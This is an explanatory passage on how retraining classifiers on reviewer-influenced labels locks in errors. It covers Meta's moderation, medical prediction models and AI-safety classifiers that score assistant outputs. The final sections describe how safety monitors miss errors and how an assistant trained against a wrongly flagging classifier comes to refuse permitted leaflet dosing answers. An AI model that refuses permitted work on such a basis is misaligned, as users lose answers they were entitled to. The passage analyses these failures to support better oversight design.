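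In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that teams had been depleted, some to half their former size, and that AI systems often misunderstand context and remove acceptable posts, especially in languages other than English. They also said that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can reverse a decision. Employees had earlier complained that there were too few measures of the models' performance, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, a criticism Meta rejects.

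These employees spoke anonymously and could not have seen a representative sample of decisions. But their account is compatible with Meta's figures, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still make many more in one language or about one kind of post. Infobae also reports that the employees worry each fault now reaches more users because AI works so much faster than people.

There is little outside evidence about appeals to Meta. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. It knew of an appeal in 296 cases and had evidence of a reply in 98 of those, but could not tell whether a person had written the reply. People choose to bring cases to the organisation, so these numbers do not measure how often Meta responds. They also do not show that the original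 decisions were wrong.

Meta says that people will keep making the most complex decisions, including the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended in June 2026 that people review difficult appeals. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs call the new models promising but ask for more assessment of the models' decisions, publication of the findings and independent oversight.

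### Whether a reversal reaches the classifier

An institution can restore a post without correcting the training data. The appeals system may change the post's status but leave the old decision in the training data. Engineers may also leave reversals out deliberately, since reviewers sometimes restore a post because the rules have changed or the company wants to make an exception.

According to heise, which draws on the Financial Times report, Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. If so, the models learned from human verdicts on contested cases, which are probably harder and more informative than most. These cases come only from people who appeal, and neither heise nor The Decoder reports whether Meta adjusted for that.

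In an older case, successful appeals failed to correct an automatic system. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of its banks of forbidden material. Such banks typically use hashing, which Tech Policy Press describes as a form of fingerprinting, to find copies and near-copies of an image. Someone had wrongly added the cartoon to the bank, and the system then removed it wherever it appeared.

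In its September 2022 decision on the case, the Oversight Board reported that 215 people had appealed removals of the cartoon and that 98 percent of them had succeeded. Reviewers had thus reversed about 210 removals, but each reversal restored only one post, and Meta did not take the image out of the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images that draw many appeals, many of them successful.

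An image bank does not learn from labels as a classifier does, and it is much easier to correct. Deleting one entry stops the removals, and the pattern is easy to see because all the appeals concern the same picture. In the medical example, by contrast, eight users successfully appeal blocks on leaflet answers that are all worded differently, and these look like unrelated mistakes unless someone groups the answers by kind.

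Reversing a label on Bluesky also leaves its cause in place. Hive, a commercial image classifier, scores each picture, and Bluesky's program uses fixed rules to turn the scores into content labels, such as "self-harm" for a score of 0.96 or above. Cancelling the label on a photograph of body art changes neither the score nor the rule, so a similar photograph will probably receive the same label. To prevent this, Bluesky would have to change the rule or Hive would have to retrain its classifier. Singh and colleagues worked from code published in 2024, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since.

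Even if every reversal reaches the training data, there may be too few to matter. In the medical example, the system stores 250 leaflet answers as violations each week. After eight successful appeals, 242 of them (97 percent) still have that label, so the next classifier will continue to block such answers.

The developer would gain more by treating the eight reversals as a reason to review similar answers. If reviewers read the other 242 blocked leaflet answers without seeing the system's decisions, they would find that most comply with the policy, and the engineers could correct the labels for the whole group before retraining. The extra reading would equal about 3 percent of the reviewers' weekly load. However, such a review can only start after somebody has appealed an answer of that kind. If parents ask for most of the leaflet answers and almost never complain, the developer may not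 receive enough appeals to notice a pattern.

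## What repeated retraining does to errors in the labels

Over many retraining rounds, an error such as the wrong labels on leaflet answers can fade, persist or grow. The result depends mainly on how closely the recorded labels follow the classifier and how the learning program handles mixed labels for one kind of answer.

### When errors fade

Suppose the developer stops blocking leaflet answers and sends all of them to reviewers, who see the classifier's verdict ("violation" or "acceptable") on each one. As before, $d$ is the deference rate and $u$ is the unaided rate, here 20 percent. Let $f(t)$ be the share of leaflet answers that the classifier marks as violations in round $t$. Reviewers copy its verdict in a share $d$ of cases and judge for themselves in the rest, so the recorded share of violations is $d f(t) + (1-d)u$.

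Some learning programs reproduce the frequencies in their training labels. If 44 percent of the labels for leaflet answers are "violation", the next classifier marks about 44 percent of leaflet answers as violations, picking them out by details of wording. In that case

$$f(t+1) = d f(t) + (1-d)u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(t+1) - u = d\,[f(t) - u].$$

The error, meaning the distance between the classifier's rate and the unaided rate, shrinks by the factor $d$ each round. The table starts with a classifier that marks every leaflet answer as a violation.

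| Rounds of retraining | $d = 0.3$ | $d = 0.6$ | $d = 0.9$ | $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 27% | 49% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 37% | 78% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 26% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 48% | 100% |

The error is almost gone after three rounds at a deference rate of 0.3, but takes between six and seven rounds to halve at 0.9. The last column describes a system that stores its automatic decisions as labels. The error never shrinks in that system because the classifier is retrained on its own decisions.

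Many systems combine automatic labels with labels from reviewers. If the system stores its own verdicts on a representative half of the leaflet answers, and reviewers with a deference rate of 0.3 judge the other half, the labels follow the classifier in 65 percent of cases. The error then shrinks as slowly as it would if reviewers judged every answer with $d = 0.65$.

After this recovery, the classifier marks 20 percent of leaflet answers as violations, as unaided reviewers would, but not necessarily the same answers.

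### When a wrong flag sustains itself

Many classifiers give all similar answers the same verdict, whichever is more common in the labels for those answers. Such a classifier clears every leaflet answer if 44 percent of them are labeled "violation", and flags every one if 51 percent are.

Suppose it currently flags them all, although most unaided reviewers would clear them. The recorded share of violations is $d + (1-d)u$, and the flag survives retraining if this is more than one half:

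$$d + (1-d)u > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d > \frac{0.5-u}{1-u}.$$

| Unaided rate $u$ | Deference rate above which a wrong flag sustains itself |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 45% | 9% |

Contested items therefore lock in first. At a deference rate of 0.3, the flag on leaflet answers disappears after one round, because only 44 percent of the labels support it. Now suppose 40 percent of unaided verdicts would be "violation" for answers that explain how doctors adjust a dose to body weight. With the same policy and reviewers, the first classifier's decision permanently determines whether these answers are flagged. If it flags them, 58 percent of the labels are "violation" and the flag stays, but if it clears them, only 28 percent are and the answers stay clear.

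Lay users' decisions in the experiment on German criminal law imply a deference rate of about 0.4. At that rate, a wrong flag would persist through retraining on any item that at least 17 percent of unaided verdicts call a violation. At deference rates above 0.5, any wrong flag persists, even one that no reviewer would have raised unaided.

Locking in the verdict on a single contested answer often does little harm, since either verdict is defensible. But the developer loses the evidence that the rule is unclear. Its records show a majority for "violation" and don't show that most reviewers would have decided the other way. Someone revising the policy on dosing advice would therefore have no reason to look at this kind of answer.

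Having three reviewers vote on each answer does not change the condition, because voting pushes shares away from one half but never across it.

The deference rate needed to keep a wrong flag depends on the threshold. If a system flags a kind of answer whenever its share of recorded violations reaches $c$, a wrong flag persists when $d$ is at least $(c-u)/(1-u)$. In the medical example, the review band starts at about 20 percent. For a kind of answer with an unaided rate of 10 percent, a deference rate of 11 percent is enough to keep it in the band, compared with 44 percent under the majority rule. A low threshold catches more violations but makes wrong flags harder to remove.

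This analysis assumes that reviewers are equally likely to copy every verdict and that flags on one kind of answer don't affect other kinds. In practice, reviewers probably copy obviously wrong flags less often, which would further protect clear cases. Classifiers also generalise, so a locked-in flag on one kind of answer can spread to similar kinds.

### Stable and optimal points

In 2020, Perdomo and co-authors gave the name performative prediction to the general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, apply the theory to labels and use its formula for repeated retraining. With small changes of notation, it is

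$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim D(\theta_t)}\, L(\hat y, h_\theta(x)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $h_\theta(x)$ is its output on item $x$, and $\hat y$ is the recorded label. $D(\theta_t)$ is the data that arise while classifier $\theta_t$ is in use, and $L$ measures disagreement between output and label. In each round, engineers choose the classifier that best fits the labels the previous classifier helped to produce.

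A stable point is a classifier that best fits the labels produced under its own influence, so retraining produces the same classifier. An optimal point is the classifier with the least disagreement when each candidate is tested on the labels it would produce. Repeated retraining can settle at a stable point that is far from optimal, because the engineers compare candidates only on labels shaped by the classifier already in use.

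For the answers about body weight, with $d = 0.3$ and $u = 0.4$, a classifier that flags them all agrees with 58 percent of the labels it helps to produce, and one that clears them all agrees with 72 percent. Both classifiers are stable, but only the one that clears is optimal. A developer that started with the flagging classifier would never discover this by retraining, because on its stored labels, switching to clearing appears to lower agreement from 58 to 42 percent.

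"Optimal" still refers to agreement with recorded labels, not with unaided judgement. Suppose 60 percent of reviewers would clear certain answers unaided, but reviewers copy the classifier's flags 60 percent of the time and its clearances only 10 percent of the time, perhaps because a flag stands out on the screen and a clearance has no mark. Flagging these answers then matches 76 percent of the resulting labels, while clearing them matches 64 percent. The optimal classifier therefore flags answers that most reviewers would have cleared, because reviewers copy flags more often.

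### Improving and worsening paths

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) tracks the quality of a whole system from one round of retraining to the next. Its central tool is the collaborative characteristic function, which maps a model's quality to the quality of the decisions people make with its help. Quality means closeness to the truth, which the firm running the system cannot observe.

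They assume that the firm collects enough data to reproduce people's latest decisions perfectly, including the mistakes. The quality of people's assisted decisions in one round is then the quality of the model in the next. One can follow the path on a graph with model quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of assisted decisions on the vertical axis:

1. The firm deploys a model of some quality, and the curve gives the quality of the decisions people make with it.
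2. If the curve is above the diagonal at that point, people improve on the model, and the next model is better.
3. If the curve is below the diagonal, people make the model's answers worse on average, and so the next model is worse.
4. Where the curve meets the diagonal, people neither improve nor worsen the answers, and the system has reached a stable point.

A continuous curve meets the diagonal at least once. If it meets the diagonal several times, where the system ends up can depend on the first model.

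In the deference model, this curve is a straight line. The share of correct assisted labels is $dc + (1-d)a$, which has slope $d$ and meets the diagonal where the classifier's accuracy $c$ equals the unaided reviewers' accuracy $a$. If reviewers are right 85 percent of the time and $d$ is 0.5, a classifier that starts at 70 percent improves to 77.5, 81.3 and 83.1 percent over three rounds of retraining. One that starts at 95 percent, perhaps because experts labelled its first training set, declines to 90, 87.5 and 86.3 percent. Both converge to 85 percent. A system therefore can't stay permanently above the accuracy of its unaided reviewers if they copy suggestions indiscriminately. They have to be better at recognising a good suggestion than at finding the answer themselves.

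As Sühr and colleagues stress, a firm without access to the truth cannot tell whether it is in a downward spiral or improving steadily. On both paths, each new classifier agrees almost perfectly with the latest labels. The firm can see how often reviewers change the classifier's verdicts, but not whether the changes are improvements. When it reaches a stable point, it doesn't know how good that point is.

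### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known best answer to draw a real curve. They used the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, but people find it hard. Each of the 1,408 participants got ten problems, with three minutes for each. The researchers excluded 119 people who had reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis.

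Some participants saw a suggested solution from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72 to 92 percent of the maximum value. People reached 89.4 percent with the weakest model, more than 17 points above its suggestions, and 92.6 percent with the strongest, a gain of about half a point that could be due to chance. The researchers therefore treat 92 percent as the stable point. A comparable group without suggestions reached 90.9 percent, so the estimated gain from the whole process is one or two points.

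That stable point is uncertain because the strongest model was the last point on the curve, and nobody tested what people would do with a better one. Also, when the researchers measured how often people found the best possible solution, instead of how much value they packed, the curve didn't meet the diagonal anywhere in the range tested.

The researchers also did not run the loop. They trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than participants' answers, and inferred the loop's path from separate groups of people. They acknowledge that models trained on people's answers would probably follow a different path.

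The size of the bonus made no detectable difference to participants' results. They received 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for every percentage point above 70, and the average result at each bonus level was between 88.6 and 90 percent. But the researchers varied payment only for people who saw no suggestions, so the result gives no direct evidence on whether a bonus would make people check suggestions more carefully, which is what a review team would want to know.

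Good suggestions are also easy to recognise in the knapsack task. The screen showed the values of the suggested solution and the participant's own, so participants only had to submit the higher one. They sometimes submitted the lower one anyway, and always choosing the better one would have raised the stable point. A reviewer deciding whether an answer contains individual dosing advice has no such numbers to compare. The improvement in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that a review system would improve.

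### Errors that add up

The errors in the first table fade only if the classifier reproduces its labels faithfully. If it exaggerates them slightly each time, retraining adds a new error while the old one shrinks. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out how large the new error can become.

In one hypothetical case, a program tags photographs. Some users tag their own photographs and others accept the program's tags. In each round, the developer trains the next version on all the earlier data plus $m$ new items with human labels and $k$ new items with the program's labels. Bias here is the difference between the program's output and human labelling in some overall statistic, such as the share of photographs tagged "dog".

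Suppose a newly trained program never exceeds the bias of its training data by more than $\delta$. This is their calibration condition. If the training data have a bias of $b$, the program's bias is at most $b + \delta$. The new human labels have no bias, so the average bias of new data is at most $\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$. Growth stops when the new data are as biased as the old, which happens at $b = \frac{k}{m}\delta$. The program's own bias is then

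$$b + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias never exceeds this limit, however many rounds follow. The limit is $2\delta$ if the program labels half of the new items and $5\delta$ if it labels 80 percent.

The same result applies to review, with the deference rate $d$ in place of $k/(m+k)$, the share of labels that come from the program. The limit is therefore $\delta/(1-d)$. If each new classifier marks violations two percentage points more often than they appear in its labels, the error settles at about 3 points when $d$ is 0.3 and at 20 points when $d$ is 0.9.

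In the first experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used small synthetic pictures, half of them dogs. They started with 50,000 human-labelled examples and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50 percent. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold. An engineer tracking only accuracy would therefore have missed the growing bias.

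The bias was still under one point after 90 rounds, which is reassuring, but $\delta$ started small and shrank as the data grew. The bias grew more when the researchers trained each model on a random 50,000 examples from the accumulated data.

A second experiment, in which models described photographs of activities, had a much larger $\delta$. For activities where 60 to 80 percent of the human labels were "female", the labels averaged 70 percent "female", but the first model answered "female" for 90 percent of the photographs. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when most of the labels came from models and 95 percent when half did. For activities with mainly male labels, the predictions became more male. Adding human labels made little difference in this experiment because most of the bias was already present in the first model's predictions.

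### Sampling or choosing the most likely label

Taori and Hashimoto attribute the contrast to whether a model reproduces the proportions of labels in its training data. If two thirds of some indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one third show doctors, a model that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse. A model that picks labels at random in the right proportions preserves the mixture. The first model corresponds to the majority rule for leaflet answers and the second to the frequency rule, and the choice between them determines whether a contested item fades or becomes permanent.

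In their test, language models completed sentences over 13 rounds, with 80 percent of the new training text coming from the models. When a model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks in its completions, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the calculated limit. The researchers had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, and it can be larger for later ones.

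A classifier that always outputs the most likely label can still behave like a sampler if it is trained until it fits every example, because it also reproduces the oddities of individual examples. Experiments in image classification support this well, but as a general claim it is a conjecture. Taori and Hashimoto used the idea to stabilise the language model that searched for the most likely text. They trained it for five times as long as usual so that it overfitted, and the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. However, the model became far worse at predicting new text.

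### One-way errors in hospital records

Reviewers may copy flags without copying clearances, and this changes the result. Suppose they judge every unflagged leaflet answer unaided but copy a share $d$ of the flags. The recorded share of violations is then $u + d(1-u)f(t)$. A classifier that reproduces frequencies no longer returns to the unaided rate but settles at

$$f = \frac{u}{1-d(1-u)}.$$

For leaflet answers, this is 26 percent when $d$ is 0.3, 38 percent when it is 0.6 and 71 percent when it is 0.9. With complete deference it is 100 percent, even if the first classifier flagged exactly the right share. Flags cause acceptable answers to be recorded as violations, and these errors are never corrected.

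*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates errors of this one-way kind using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10 percent of the patients died. In the simulated scenario, clinicians act on a model's predictions of death. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment and die as a result, so the record seems to confirm the prediction.

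The patient records were real, but the model's influence was simulated. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the program changed the recorded outcome to death with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. It never changed a death to a survival. The change is meant to represent a different outcome for the patient, but the calculation only changes a label, so it applies equally well to a reviewer who copies wrong flags.

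The researchers set the first model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20 percent, meaning that it predicted death for 20 percent of survivors. After each update, they reset the threshold to keep that rate at 20 percent on the stored data. With complete trust, the rate on separate, uncorrupted test data kept rising. The increase did not appear in the stored data because many of the false alarms were labeled there as deaths.

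Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), also failed to reveal the problem. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It stayed nearly constant for a simple model because the updates raised everyone's scores without much changing their order. A review system that monitored only AUC could flag a much larger number of acceptable answers every month without any drop in AUC.

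Adam and colleagues also compared retraining with leaving the model alone. When labels were uncorrupted, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained only on the earliest years. When the feedback loop corrupted the labels, the old model did better. A developer who can't measure the loop therefore has to choose between a classifier that slowly goes out of date and one that is trained on its own errors.

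When clinicians trusted the model less, false positives grew considerably more slowly. Clinicians' own error rate made little difference, at least between 1 and 20 percent. Reducing trust as the model got worse helped with one type of model but not with another. This adjustment required measuring the model's errors on uncorrupted data, which clinicians in a real hospital would not have.

Once reviewers start to follow a classifier, its recall against their labels goes up, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Adam and colleagues propose detecting the loop by testing for such a jump after deployment. With only 100 original training cases, the test needed 40 new cases to detect the loop, and by then the false positive rate had risen from 5 to 25 percent. With 1,000 original cases, it needed 440 new ones, but the rate had barely changed. The test requires labels from before the classifier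 was in use, and a real change in the patients could also trigger it.

### How engineers' choices affect the growth

In 2022, Adam and colleagues studied which technical choices make errors grow faster. They added data on income and credit risk to the hospital records and assumed that every false positive became a training label, as happens when nobody reviews automatic decisions.

On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19 percent. A threshold with a 9 percent rate had a slightly lower F1 score at first but gave better results from about the fourth year of updates. The researchers recommend choosing a threshold by simulating several rounds of retraining, because the best classifier in the first week may not be the best after a year.

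Correcting labels limited the deterioration more than raising the threshold did. One study compared a model whose higher threshold gave it a false positive rate of 10 percent with a model that had a rate of 20 percent but had a random half of its errors corrected before retraining. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, yet the second deteriorated much less. Raising the threshold removes only the false positives that scored just above the old one. Random correction also reaches errors with high scores, so the next model gets some correct labels for every kind of case.

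More flexible models were more vulnerable to label errors. At a false positive rate of 20 percent, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simpler model with few adjustable parameters, although the network was better when the labels were clean. At 10 percent there was no clear difference. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting every example substantially slowed the deterioration.

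Overfitting helped in Taori and Hashimoto's language model experiment but hurt in the hospital simulation because the errors came from different sources. In the language model experiment, the labels were a fair mixture and the model exaggerated it, so a closer fit reduced the exaggeration. In the hospital simulation, the labels themselves were wrong, so a model that fitted them more closely learned more of the mistakes. Engineers who don't know which problem they have can't choose the remedy by looking at the model alone.

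Adam and colleagues also tested how often to retrain. Frequent small updates were no worse than rare large ones when the engineers kept all earlier data, but they were clearly worse with a sliding window, which discards old data as new data arrive, because the original clean labels disappeared from the training set.

Keeping old data helps only if the old labels are sound. Suppose the error was there from the start, as with the leaflet answers, and $d$ is 0.3. If engineers train each classifier only on the latest round, less than 1 percent of the error remains after four rounds. If they train on all the labels collected since the first classifier went into use, 12 percent remains, because the worst labels are still in the training data. A developer should therefore keep labels that people gave before any classifier could influence them, and be more willing to discard labels from a period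 when a bad classifier was in use.

The wrong labels are hard to find afterwards. The researchers tried methods that identify mislabelled examples by their effect on the model or by the model's low confidence in them. These worked fairly well on random errors in the income data, but errors that came from the classifier were harder to find. On the credit data, no method found the classifier's errors more often than chance.

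On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was the crude one of leaving out every new case that the model had predicted as positive. In review, this would mean training on none of the answers that the classifier blocked or flagged. It worked in the simulation because the original training data still supplied clean examples of deaths. A developer whose earliest labels are already assisted has no comparable set of clean examples.

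### When treatment changes the outcome

In medicine, a model can also spoil its future training data by being useful. If it warns that a patient is getting worse and doctors prevent the decline, the record shows a patient with alarming signs who did well. A new model trained on such records learns that the signs are harmless.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to influenza vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, which lowers the measured risk, and an updated estimate may then suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary. They show that with repeated updating, the score can either settle at a value that predicts its own effect or alternate indefinitely between a high value and a low one.

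A higher score makes a reviewer more likely to record a violation, so errors due to deference move the next classifier in the same direction. Review errors therefore don't swing like those in the hospital, where a higher risk score leads to more treatment and fewer bad outcomes, which moves the next score in the opposite direction. The hospital's recorded outcomes are also true, unlike labels copied from a wrong flag, but they don't show what would have happened without the warning.

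Colacci, Adam and colleagues measured part of this effect at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, the hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. For a 2025 research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, the researchers examined 100 consecutive alerts using clinician surveys and patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed.

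The researchers then simulated retraining with different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient from deteriorating. The simulation closest to what they had observed used a rate of 10 percent. They conclude that retraining CHARTwatch would change its AUC by less than 2 percent at any one interval, but the effects add up over time. Five rounds could lower the AUC by up to about 10 percent if each came close to the limit. Leaving patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate out of the retraining data may reduce the damage, since these are the patients whom the alert may have saved.

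A larger simulation by Vaid and colleagues, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions, found more damage. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), a model predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies, after retraining. The CHARTwatch estimate has the advantage of starting from what clinicians did, but it comes from one hospital and only 100 alerts. The two estimates also use different measures. The Boston simulation showed that AUC can remain steady while false alarms increase, so a small change in AUC is not enough to show that retraining is safe.

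## The loop in classifiers of acceptable AI behaviour

Most of the systems described so far judge material that other people write. If a classifier wrongly flags a kind of post, people keep writing such posts, and reviewers may still discover the mistake. But an AI developer controls both the classifier and the assistant whose answers it scores. The developer can train the assistant against the classifier until the assistant stops giving the flagged answers, which leaves reviewers with none of those answers to label.

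### What developers do with the scores

A developer can use a classifier of acceptable behaviour at four points.

| Use | What happens to a wrongly flagged kind of answer | Effect on the next labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer removes examples of it, so the assistant learns to give it less often | Fewer such answers reach reviewers |
| Rewarding or penalising outputs in training | The assistant earns less reward for it and gives it less often | Fewer such answers, and eventually none |
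| Blocking outputs in use | The user gets a refusal or another model's answer | The store holds the classifier's own verdict or no label |
| Choosing what people review | Reviewers see it with a flag | Assisted labels for flagged answers, few labels for the rest |

Blocking and selection work much as they do in content moderation, but filtering and reward have no counterpart there. They are used to train the model, and a social network doesn't train the people who post on it.

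Classifiers check every user request to Anthropic's models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic says most blocked queries may instead receive a response from its next-most-capable model. The user then gets an answer, but Fable 5 may never write the response that a reviewer would need to see.

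Exchanges that a classifier flags sometimes go to a second classifier instead of a human reviewer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In one version, about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage. Violations that the first classifier misses never reach the second, just as they would never reach a human reviewer.

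### Where the training labels come from

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early OpenAI system that took its examples from live traffic. Engineers scored a large random sample of production data with their latest moderation model, then picked items to label either at random, for a high score, or for a score near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Choosing by score found up to 22 times more undesired content than choosing at random, which matters when only 0.04 percent of sampled prompts involve self-harm. The random selection kept some of the data representative of all traffic.

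The checks on these labels had the same weakness as other reviews that examine only flagged items. For each category, auditors took ten items labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50 percent, and used the second group to estimate how much the labellers had missed. The estimate therefore left out anything that both the labellers and the model had missed. To find mislabelled examples, the engineers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and looked for labels in one half that disagreed with the predictions of the model trained on the other. This method finds isolated mistakes but not an error that occurs in both halves, such as the labels on leaflet answers.

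Some newer classifiers learn from invented examples instead. Anthropic's developers write a "constitution", a document listing what is allowed and forbidden, and a language model generates examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses such synthetic data for a policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a similar method for a filter that anyone can download. Its developers fix the constitution before generating any examples, and each rule covers both the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to preserve, such as victim support or journalism.

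A developer who trains a classifier only on examples written by a language model has no loop from review decisions to labels, and this is the best reason to doubt that the problem affects the most advanced safeguards. The loop can return in two less direct ways, though no one has published a measurement of either. First, the language model's standard for what is acceptable comes from its earlier training, which earlier classifiers may have shaped. Second, developers revise the examples after seeing what happens in use, and what they see depends on what the current classifier flags and who complains.

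Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such revision. The company launched with a very broad biology classifier and then adjusted which topics counted as in scope. It says elsewhere that user feedback helps guide its efforts to reduce false positives. Complaints therefore work like appeals in moderation, and they too depend on users noticing the intervention. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces an announcement in which Anthropic said it would make one of Fable 5's safeguards visible, after calling the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff".

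A low flag rate does not show that the flags are right. For some of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Such a target fixes how many exchanges the classifier flags but not which ones. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier one. The rate would also fall if the assistant had learned to refuse more questions by itself, because refusals give the classifier little to flag.

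### People who rate AI answers with an AI's help

When people do label AI outputs, they may see another AI's opinion first. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Raters decided whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from more careful raters. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while a typical unaided rater was right on 75.1 percent.

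The researchers then set aside the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, which resemble a review band. There, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters 71.3 percent. Separate groups of raters judged these sentences with different parts of the AI's output on the screen:

- Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help). They did no worse when it was wrong.
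- Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well reached 84 to 86 percent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall they gained nothing measurable.
- Raters who saw two opposing arguments did about as well as unaided raters in both cases, and may simply have ignored them.

By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters from the same pool to 82.7 percent on the full set. Evidence alone no longer detectably helped raters, and the display with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. A developer that tests its reviewing screen only once, with new raters, could therefore keep using a display that later makes the labels less accurate.

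Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, extended the work to reading, general knowledge and spotting deception by AI systems. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but their 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. This suggests that they mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom became better at catching bad ones. Showing two answers did no measurable harm, which fits the finding from the German criminal-law experiment that people defer less when a display does not recommend a single verdict.

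Both studies directly measured people judging AI outputs or behaviour, so the case for deference here does not rely on evidence from moderation or medicine. But their questions had answers that researchers could check, and whether dosing advice is "individual" has no such answer. Raters might defer more when they have less to check against. Neither study trained a new AI rater on the assisted labels.

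### How a leaflet answer disappears

In the medical example, the system blocks all 250 leaflet answers each week and stores them as violations, although only 50 break the policy. Suppose users ask 500 questions a week about the usual dose of a medicine. The assistant gives a leaflet answer to 250 of them and tells the user to ask a pharmacist in the other 250 cases.

The developer next trains the assistant, using the classifier's score as part of the reward. A common method maximises the reward $r$ while penalising the assistant for moving too far from its present behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the present probability of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty, the best new behaviour is

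$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If leaflet answers earn $\lambda$ less reward than referrals to a pharmacist, each round multiplies their odds by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda = 2.3\beta$, each round cuts the odds to a tenth of their previous value. The assistant then quotes a leaflet in 45 answers per week after one round, five per week after two, and about one every two weeks after three.

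Suppose the developer becomes suspicious after the first week. From then on, reviewers judge every remaining leaflet answer without seeing the score, and they make no mistakes. The engineers add these labels to the ones already in the store and retrain the classifier weekly. The table compares an assistant that the developer leaves unchanged with one that the developer keeps training against the classifier.

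| Weeks of correct review | Leaflet answers that week, assistant left alone | Stored labels that are "violation" | Leaflet answers that week, assistant trained | Stored labels that are "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100% | 250 | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 60% | 45 | 88% |
| 2 | 250 | 47% | 5 | 87% |
| 3 | 250 | 40% | 0 or 1 | 87% |

A classifier that follows the majority of its labels clears leaflet answers after two weeks if the assistant stays the same. If the assistant keeps learning from the classifier, the share stays at 87 percent. The wrong flag survives retraining because correct labels stop arriving, and deference does not contribute. In the earlier case, a wrong flag could survive only if reviewers copied it often enough.

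The engineers could throw away the 250 old labels. The next classifier would then clear leaflet answers after one week, since 36 of the 45 new labels would be "acceptable". But correcting the classifier would not make the assistant go back to quoting leaflets. Its training would then neither penalise nor reward these answers, so if the developer measures drift from the latest version of the assistant, the odds would stay at one to ten.

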